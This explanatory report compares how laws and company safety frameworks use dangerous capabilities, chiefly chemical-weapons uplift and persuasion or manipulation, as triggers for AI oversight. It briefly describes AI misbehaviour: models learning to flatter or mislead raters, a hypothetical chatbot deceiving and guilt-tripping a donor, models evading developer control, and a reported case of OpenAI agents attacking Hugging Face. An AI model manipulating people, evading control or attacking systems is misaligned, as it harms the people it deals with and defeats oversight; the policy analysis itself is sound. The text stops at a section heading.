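# Persuasion, manipulation and chemical weapons knowledge in language models as triggers for regulation

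## What a capability trigger is

A capability trigger is a rule that gives the developer of an AI model duties because of what the model can do, regardless of how it has been used. The developer may have to add safeguards, protect the model against theft, report to a government or hold back a release. These rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The idea took shape in 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. Nearly every list of capabilities that such rules might cover includes help with weapons of mass destruction. People disagree about whether persuasion and manipulation belong on these lists too, and some of the reasons for including biological weapons apply only partly to chemical ones.

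### Abilities that nobody designed

A general-purpose model learns from examples, unlike ordinary software, which follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) outlines the training process. Developers feed very large numbers of examples to a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next word or piece of a word. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar or chemistry. A later round of training teaches the model to follow instructions and decline certain requests.

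Language models learn useful and harmful skills together because their training text includes chemistry lessons, sales letters and political speeches. Often the same skill is both useful and harmful, since what helps a scientist develop a medicine may also help a terrorist develop a poison. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a developer could produce a model skilled in deception or weapons design without intending to.

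A developer also cannot tell from the plan for building a model what the model will be able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that a model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, while particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly. Other researchers dispute that these jumps are real, but even a skill that grows smoothly stays unknown until somebody tests for it, and the list of possible tasks is far too long to test in full. Abilities also grow after release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers, and a model with a search engine or a calculator can do things that it cannot do alone. Capability triggers therefore rely on tests after training, repeated as the model and its tools change.

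Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow systems from their proposal, even dangerous ones. People who build programs to search for toxic compounds can foresee the harm, and more targeted laws can deal with them.

### From capability to duty

A capability trigger has five parts: a named capability, a route from it to harm, a threshold, a test and a duty. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a good example because it contains all five and covers both chemical weapons and manipulation, though it is a company policy that binds only Google.

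The first step in defining a trigger is to name the capability. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities, including "persuasion and manipulation" and "weapons acquisition". Google names three domains of deliberate misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

The next part is the route to harm, which developers call a risk model or threat model. For chemistry, the route might start with a person who wants to carry out an attack but has little training and lacks the knowledge. A model explains what he does not understand and corrects his mistakes, so he succeeds where he would have given up, and people die. Any step can fail. For example, he may not get the materials, or the police may notice him. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, complained that companies mostly asked whether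 such a route was possible and neglected how likely it was, which can make the resulting rules too strict.

The route is then used to set a capability threshold, the stated level of ability at which the duties begin. Google looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the route. A model reaches Google's CBRN threshold if, in reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". Deciding whether a model has reached that point takes a good deal of judgement. Koessler and colleagues would prefer to start from a stated limit on risk, as aviation regulators do when they allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. They concede that nobody can yet estimate risks from AI well enough for such a limit to settle decisions. They advise using the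 limit to help set the capability threshold, and then basing decisions mainly on the threshold.

Then the developer tests the model. Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations and sets an alert level somewhat below the real threshold, so that a model does not pass the threshold unnoticed between rounds of testing. Its testers also try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that outsiders would probably add. Results are seldom a clear yes or no. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

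The last element of a capability trigger is the duty it imposes. At Google, this duty has two main parts. The company protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. It also limits what users can do with the model, for instance by training it to refuse some requests, monitoring conversations and checking who the users are. Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, Google's staff must set out a reasoned argument, known as a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Shevlane and colleagues went further, arguing that sufficiently worrying evaluation results should lead a developer to delay a planned training run or pause one already under way.

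### How it differs from a compute threshold and from a ban

A compute threshold is a level of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations, that regulators use as a first sign that a model may need oversight. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is therefore equivalent to about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week.

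A training compute threshold is attractive for practical reasons. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and the owner of the data centre can check the figure. Most small firms fall below the threshold because they cannot afford enough chips to reach it. Capability tests, by contrast, can't be run until there is a model to test.

But computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. The threshold is also hard to set. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10²⁵ operations at the frontier of the time, where models might already have dangerous abilities, and warned that a threshold of 10²⁴ might burden developers needlessly. Training computation has since become a weaker guide to capability, because developers now get better results by letting a model compute for longer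 while it answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the computation spent on initial training as its example of a measure that can go wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations may need only 10²⁴ in a system that computes for longer when answering. None of the existing rules based on computation attaches a duty to computation at the time of use.

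Heim and Koessler treat a compute threshold only as an initial filter. It picks out the models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests then help to determine which safeguards those models need. On this view, a failure of the compute threshold matters mainly because a dangerous model might escape testing.

Unlike a ban on a use, a capability trigger can apply before anyone misuses a model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites one such ban, Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which prohibits AI practices that deploy subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban depends on what a system does to people, so a capability trigger would cover a model that the ban does not, such as one that could manipulate a million voters but that nobody has used this way.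 Anderljung and colleagues defend intervening earlier because nobody can predict who will use a general-purpose model, and rules for identifiable users in safety-critical sectors do not cover a criminal using a chatbot. However, a trigger also burdens developers whose models have harmed no one.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

A rule must distinguish persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion more carefully than everyday speech does. Akbulut and her co-authors at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, take their distinctions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, provided the person could in principle resist it. It includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works through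 relevant facts and sound reasons. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it relies on threats or other pressures that leave no real choice.

Suppose a charity's chatbot asks a woman for 20 dollars to buy mosquito nets. In one version, it tells her what a net costs, gives an independent estimate of how many deaths the nets prevent, says the estimate is uncertain, and leaves the decision to her. In another, it has learned earlier in the conversation that she feels guilty about her late father, and it mentions him just before asking for the money. It also falsely claims that a donor will double her gift if she pays within ten minutes. The invented donor is deception. The reminder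 of her father is manipulation without deception, because it need not give her any false belief. Threatening to publish the conversation unless she paid would be coercion.

She may give the same 20 dollars in both versions, and the nets may do the same good. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines a person's deliberation. It causes outcome harm only if the person changes course and is worse off for it. Honest persuasion can also end badly. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good arguments convince someone to feed a child a nutritious meal, and that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it.

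They also admit that the distinction between persuasion and manipulation is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid medical evidence and shame the client about his body in the same conversation. A threshold for persuasion in general would count the honest appeal for mosquito nets as evidence of danger if it worked well enough, whereas a threshold for manipulation alone would require testers to separate the manipulative parts of a conversation from the honest ones. Google chose manipulation and labels its threshold exploratory, but its wording depends largely on how far a model can change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, which honest argument can also do.

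### Uplift and marginal risk

Information about weapons was available in libraries and online long before language models, so a trigger should be based on the difference a model makes, which can be described as uplift or marginal risk. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by existing tools and released models.

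A model's uplift can depend heavily on what it is compared with, as an invented example shows. Of 100 novices who attempt a difficult task with textbooks and a search engine, 10 succeed. Of another 100 who also have a new model, 25 succeed, so the uplift is 15 successes per hundred. But if 22 would succeed with an older model that anyone can already download, the new model adds only 3 successes per hundred over the older one.

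To estimate risk from the success rate at a task, one has to know how many people attempt it and how often success leads to an attack. If 20 people a year attempt the task and one in fifty of those who succeed carries out an attack, the expected number of attacks per year is 0.04 without any model, 0.088 with the older model and 0.10 with the new one. The new model adds one attack in about 17 years compared with having no model, but its marginal risk, measured against the older model, is one attack in about 83 years.

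The choice of baseline can thus determine whether a model crosses a threshold. A baseline without AI attributes danger to a developer's model that would exist without that model. A baseline that includes every released model allows the danger to grow gradually, since a series of developers may each add only 3 successes per hundred. For its thresholds, Google measures a model's help against a baseline without generative AI. When it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. A model that reaches the threshold can therefore be released with lighter safeguards than the threshold alone would suggest.

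### Why chemical weapons sit with the other three

The grouping is older than AI. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and governments have tended to plan for them together ever since. The four are similar enough for AI policy to group them too, as Google does by setting a single threshold for all of them. All can injure many people at once, specialist knowledge has been one of the obstacles to making them, and testing whether a model lowers that obstacle is broadly similar in each field.

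Chemical and biological weapons differ in ways that affect where a threshold should lie. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so the harm it does depends on how much of it reaches people, and it stops spreading once it has dispersed or broken down. Some pathogens spread from person to person, so a small release could, in the worst case, grow into an epidemic far from where it began. Toxins fall in between because living things produce them, but they do not multiply in the victim or spread from person to person.

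Chemical and biological weapons also differ in the materials they require. A chemical attack on many people takes a correspondingly large amount of material, which export officials, treaty inspectors and watchful suppliers may notice, while a biological agent can be grown from a small sample. Knowledge is therefore a smaller share of what a chemical attacker lacks, so a model that supplies only knowledge should, other things being equal, raise the risk of a chemical attack by less than the risk of a biological one. How much less is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back.

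The scale of harm matters most when a rule applies only to catastrophes. Shevlane and colleagues define extreme harm as around tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no chemical attack by a non-state group has come close to that. A threshold that high might never apply to chemical weapons, even if a model made smaller attacks much easier. In April 2026 Google added a lower CBRN tier for attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". Many chemical attacks seem to belong in that tier, though Google does not assign types of weapon to tiers.

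## What current laws and company policies require

Most rules for advanced AI models mention chemical weapons, but few mention persuasion or manipulation. In the European Union, developers of very large models must assess both dangers. California requires large developers to plan for chemical weapons but not for persuasion, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a policy with a threshold that covers chemical weapons, but only Google has one for manipulation.

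None of these laws sets a threshold for a particular dangerous ability. They determine which developers are covered mainly by how much computation was used in training, and largely let those developers set and apply their own capability thresholds. Company policies therefore matter more than voluntary documents usually do. California can fine a large developer for violating the safety framework that the developer wrote and published.

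### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates general-purpose models most heavily when they have "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other firms build on the model.

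The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions neither weapons nor persuasion. Only Recital 110 gives examples, which include lower barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the spread of disinformation. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but create no duties.

Article 51 applies these rules to a model if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as the size of the training data and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size.

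Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, sale or use. It must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

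These duties apply once a model is classified as having systemic risk, even if no one has yet shown that it can help someone poison people or sway voters. Articles 51 and 55 therefore use a very general capability trigger, in which a model comes under the rules because of its overall ability, with computation used as a proxy. Its specific abilities in chemistry or persuasion then affect how much mitigation the developer must do.

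Article 5 bans certain practices outright, for AI systems of any size. Its ban on manipulation applies only when three conditions are all met. The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the company did not intend the distortion, since the text covers techniques with that "objective, or the effect". A companion ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

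The EU AI Act does not ban ordinary persuasion. Recital 29 exempts common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, when they comply with the law. A chatbot that sells insurance using accurate information and no pressure does not breach Article 5, even if it outsells every human agent.

The bans have applied since February 2025, and national authorities enforce them with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models belongs to the Commission and began later. Their duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise a breach until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to:

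- demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91)
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model through an interface or to its source code (Article 92)
- require a developer to comply with its duties or mitigate a risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93)
- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

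A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, so the Commission's new powers apply first to newer models.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is too general to identify which risks a developer should test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, identifies them. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. Those that refuse have to convince the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined.

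The Code's safety and security chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN risk is that a model enables attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. It covers every stage of an attack, from designing a weapon and acquiring materials to releasing it. The Code sets no minimum number of victims and does not rank the four kinds of weapon, so a signatory cannot skip chemical weapons on the ground that biological weapons are worse.

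The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It singles out long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

This is the only text among the current laws and codes that treats a model's persuasive ability as a danger in itself. Its scope is unclear. The word "distortion" suggests manipulation, but the Code lists persuasion separately from deception and counts a significant increase in persuasive capability as part of the risk. On a broad reading, a signatory must assess a model that persuades people with honest arguments if someone could use that ability to influence a whole electorate.

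For each specified risk, signatories to the Code work through scenarios, test the model and use risk tiers to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Code, these tiers should be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities. Each company chooses where to set its tiers, so two signatories can treat the same model differently. Before release, signatories send the Commission a report justifying their decision.

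### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", which it defines in three parts. The first is scale: the model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second is a list of routes to that harm:

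- the model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The third part excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose model. A developer can therefore invoke the exclusion if a textbook gives substantially the same chemical advice as its model, but not if the only other source is a rival chatbot.

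The law names chemical weapons but not persuasion. It could cover manipulation only indirectly, because it counts theft by false pretence as theft. Its definition would include a model that, acting without supervision, tricked a bank's staff into transferring more than $1 billion. It would not include a model that swung an election, because that would cause neither the injuries nor the property damage the law requires.

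A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the capability thresholds at which a model could pose such a risk and the safeguards that follow, but the law does not set those thresholds. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

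New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, dealt with "critical harm", which meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage, and it too named chemical weapons. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's, with the same figure of 50 people and the same four types of weapon. It does not mention persuasion either. The most important difference for a developer is that New York allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators in other states have also taken up the subject, including in Illinois with SB 315.

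On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, September 2026). Its main addition to existing requirements is the external auditor, which California's law does not require. The reported terms concern how a company supervises itself and include no threshold for chemical weapons or persuasion.

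### Google's framework

Google's main CBRN threshold, the critical level, covers harm at severe scale. A model reaches the lower threshold, the tracked level, if it creates a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. Google gives no casualty figures for "severe" or "significant", so outsiders cannot tell which level a given chemical attack would fall under.

At both levels, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards before it releases the model outside the company. The critical level also requires a safety case. Google does not restrict its internal use of a model on grounds of misuse at either level, because it considers its background checks and access controls sufficient against insiders. If a model at the critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google says it aims to inform the authorities but does not promise to.

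A model reaches Google's manipulation level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specified high-stakes settings, and if one could reasonably expect this to add harm at severe scale. Google has no tracked level for manipulation, so a model that could do significant but not severe harm by manipulating people falls below every threshold, while a model that could do comparable harm through chemical weapons reaches one.

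Google recommends the same protection against model theft, called Security Level 2+, for both critical levels. It starts from the second of five levels on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, and adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, such as round-the-clock monitoring and mock attacks by skilled testers. Google recommends no more than this for chemical and biological weapons because the people a model would help most are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. For manipulation, it considers costlier security unjustified because harm develops more slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

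Google can accept weaker security than recommended if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), treats biological and chemical weapons as a single category with two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The framework compares this assistance with the tools available in 2021, and because that baseline is fixed, small gains from successive models add up. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must have strong security against theft while still developing it and strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

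A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it carries out the full production of a biological threat without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its example of a highly dangerous new threat is a biological agent with high mortality that spreads easily, so a new chemical weapon would have to be comparably dangerous in some other way to qualify.

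OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats are potentially more severe, and it uses the biological results to judge the whole category, chemistry included. This works as long as a model's abilities in the two fields rise together. A model that is unusually strong in chemistry could stay under the High threshold because the tests focused on biology. A model that reaches High in biology also gets safeguards against chemical misuse, even if it is weak in chemistry.

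The duties in OpenAI's framework apply only to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold is far lower, at 50 people. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to establish that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

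OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying the risk did not meet the framework's criteria. The company still prohibits certain political uses and investigates influence operations, but the framework no longer requires it to do anything when a model reaches a given level of persuasive ability.

European law brought the subject back in a second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It sets out how the company complies with California's law and the European Code. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The newer document has three tiers for CBRN, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Its account of severe harm, however, includes a single incident with more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses. California's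 law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, which matters for chemical attacks because they can injure many more people than they kill.

Harmful manipulation is one of the four risk categories in the newer document, as the Code requires, but it is the only one without tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address influence operations better than testing before release. That is hard to reconcile with the Code, which calls for measurable tiers based on capabilities, and the Commission now has the power to object.

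On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, said only that the company would "evolve" the framework. The planned changes concern monitoring, security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Neither account mentions new thresholds for chemistry or returning persuasion to the framework.

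The April 2025 version was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in any category, so its case gives an idea of how the duty to halt works in practice. OpenAI had already paused many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, while others that met the new requirements continued. The company itself decided when each paused workload could resume.

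### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect on 24 February 2026, also groups chemical and biological weapons together. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches the second threshold, CB-2, if it can significantly help more capable attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, with novel weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of past catastrophes such as Covid-19.

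CB-2 seems to be written with pandemics in mind, so in practice CB-1 is the threshold that matters for chemical weapons. For models that reach CB-1, Anthropic uses automated filters to block dangerous exchanges and protects the weights against theft.

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). It now relies more on published reports about risks and plans for reducing them, and it has no threshold for persuasion or manipulation. As a signatory of the European Code, Anthropic must still assess harmful manipulation in models it sells in the EU.

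### The rules side by side

| Rule | What brings a model under it | Chemical weapons | Persuasion and manipulation | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Only as an example in the preamble | Only disinformation, in the preamble | Binding; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Use of a banned technique, by a system of any size | Not covered | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Binding; fines up to 7% of turnover or €35 million |
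| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk under the Act, if the developer has signed | Named, within CBRN | Named, as harmful manipulation | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with Article 55 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Named; more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Only as part of theft or extortion by an unsupervised model | Binding; up to $1 million per violation |
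| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Named; same scale as California | Not named | Binding from January 2027; up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | The company's signature | No threshold reported | No threshold reported | Voluntary |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Tests of new frontier models | Critical and tracked CBRN levels | One exploratory critical level | Company policy |
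| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tests of new frontier models | High and Critical, combined with biology | None since April 2025 | Company policy |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The definitions in California's law and the EU Act | Three CBRN tiers | A category without tiers | Published to meet legal duties |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's own assessment of its models | CB-1 and CB-2, combined with biology | None | Company policy |

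### One model under every rule

Suppose a company called Alder, with annual revenue of $2 billion, plans to release a model worldwide in February 2027. Training the model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In Alder's tests, the model persuades 30 of 100 people to move their savings to a different fund, while professional advisers persuade 22. In a chemistry study using harmless tasks, 24 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 18 with a search engine alone.

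In the EU, Alder has duties before it runs either test, because its model was trained with 30 times the threshold amount of computation. It must notify the Commission and then assess the model's systemic risks. If Alder has signed the Code, it has to examine both results. For persuasion, it might consider what would happen if a political group used the model on millions of voters before a referendum. For chemistry, it has to judge whether six more successes per hundred significantly lower the barriers for an attacker. Neither result prevents the release, but Alder must place the model in its own risk tiers, add safeguards where the risk is too high and explain its decision to the Commission, which can demand more.

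Article 5 does not apply to the test results, because persuading people to change funds is legal. A broker in Lisbon would violate it if the broker's chatbot, built on Alder's model, frightened elderly customers with invented bank failures until they put their savings into a worthless fund. The Portuguese authorities could then fine the broker. They could fine Alder if it sold such a chatbot itself.

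California's law also applies, since Alder exceeds both the computation and the revenue thresholds. Alder must publish a framework, assess catastrophic risk and report on the model at release. It can leave out the persuasion result. The chemical result belongs in the assessment, but Alder could reasonably conclude that it falls short of catastrophic risk. Help that gets six more novices in a hundred through a task may not be "expert-level", and much of it may be information available in a library. Alder would then publish a summary of its assessment and would not have to add any safeguard. New York's law leads to the same outcome, with a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents.

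Alder's duties under a company policy depend on whose policy it copies:

- **Google's:** the chemical result probably misses the critical level but could reach the tracked one, in which case Alder assesses the remaining risk before release. The persuasion result is a warning sign and no more. Moving savings may count as a high-stakes context, but Alder would also need a plausible route from there to severe harm. If it found one, it would owe a safety case and Security Level 2+.
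- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework:** the persuasion result triggers nothing. The chemical result might not either, because Alder would look first at its biological tests. If those showed that the model gave novices meaningful help compared with 2021, the safeguards would cover chemistry too.
- **Anthropic's:** modest help probably does not amount to the significant help that CB-1 requires, and there is no threshold for the persuasion result to cross.

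A stronger chemical result would change much of this. If 60 of 100 novices succeeded with the model on tasks that closely matched the hard parts of a real attack, Alder would have trouble denying that the help was meaningful, significant or expert-level. The model would probably reach OpenAI's High threshold and CB-1, and California would expect Alder to apply the safeguards that its own framework prescribes. It would remain uncertain whether the model reached Google's critical level, which depends on both how much the model helps and how many people a chemical attack would harm.

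A stronger persuasion result would change much less. If the model persuaded 60 people in 100, Alder would have to give a more thorough answer under the Code and might reach Google's exploratory level. Its duties in California and New York, and under the other two company policies, would stay the same.

The amount of computation used to train a model can matter more than either result. If Alder had trained an equally capable model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the European duties would still apply to it, but the two state laws would not. With 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the presumption in Article 51 would not apply either. The Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities or impact, but until then only Article 5 and any policy Alder had voluntarily adopted would apply.

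## The case for letting dangerous capabilities trigger oversight

Alder's duties in that example depend more on how much computation it used than on what its model can do. The researchers who first argued for capability triggers, in two papers in 2023, wanted capabilities to matter more than computation. Anderljung and colleagues explained why the most advanced models are hard to regulate, and Shevlane and colleagues described how tests for dangerous abilities should guide decisions about training and release. Both groups included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some of the people proposing the new duties worked for companies that would have to carry them out.

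Neither paper sets the argument out in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. A developer can produce a model with dangerous abilities without meaning to.
2. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them.
3. Punishment does not deter people who expect to die in an attack or to get away with it.
4. Only a few developers can test the most capable models and build safeguards into them.
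5. Those developers should therefore have duties before release, starting at the level of ability that makes severe harm possible.

Anderljung and colleagues only partly explain why punishment after the fact would not be enough. They write that for harms this serious "ex post remedies will be insufficient", and that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments are harder to regulate than companies. The argument fits some dangerous abilities much better than others, though proponents apply it to all of them.

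### Dangers that nobody intended

Ordinary law may not be enough to deal with dangerous models, because not every developer of one meant to build it. Anderljung and colleagues note that it is easier to hold developers liable for harm they intended or foresaw, and the developer of a general-purpose model usually intends no harm. A duty to test before release applies whatever the developer's intentions.

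Help with chemical weapons fits this description, but the examples available in 2023 were weak. Anderljung and colleagues cited a drug-discovery program that researchers had deliberately set to look for toxic molecules, but their own proposal excludes narrow systems of this kind. Their other example was an agent built on a language model, which sometimes complied with requests involving illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

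Persuasion is less of a surprise, partly because companies build chatbots to sell things. In research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, each tenfold increase in training computation added only about 1.8 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, a gain that a developer can roughly predict from earlier models. Manipulation is harder to foresee. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and a model can earn good ratings by flattering or misleading the raters. This training may therefore make a model more manipulative without anyone intending it.

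### Releases that nobody can undo

In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues give LLaMA as an example of how models spread. Meta offered this language model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted its weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Even without a leak, other developers commonly matched or improved on a new model within one to two years. A thief could also take the weights before release, which is partly why Anderljung and colleagues consider requiring licences to develop the riskiest models as well as to release them.

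The paper says open release can be "an important public good" and recommends holding back only models with potentially dangerous abilities, until developers can release them safely.

A leaked model that could coach a novice in chemistry would be about as useful to an attacker ten years later, because the chemistry does not change. Controls on materials would still hinder the attacker. A leaked persuasive model might lose some of its power once rival campaigns had the same tool and audiences grew wary, though the evidence that audiences would grow wary is weak. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective against manipulation, and people who use AI often are as easily deceived as other people.

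Some of the most worrying cases of manipulation involve companion chatbots, which tens of millions of people use. A company that keeps its chatbot's weights private can change or withdraw the model overnight, so the argument that a released model can't be recalled is weak in those cases.

### Punishment that comes too late

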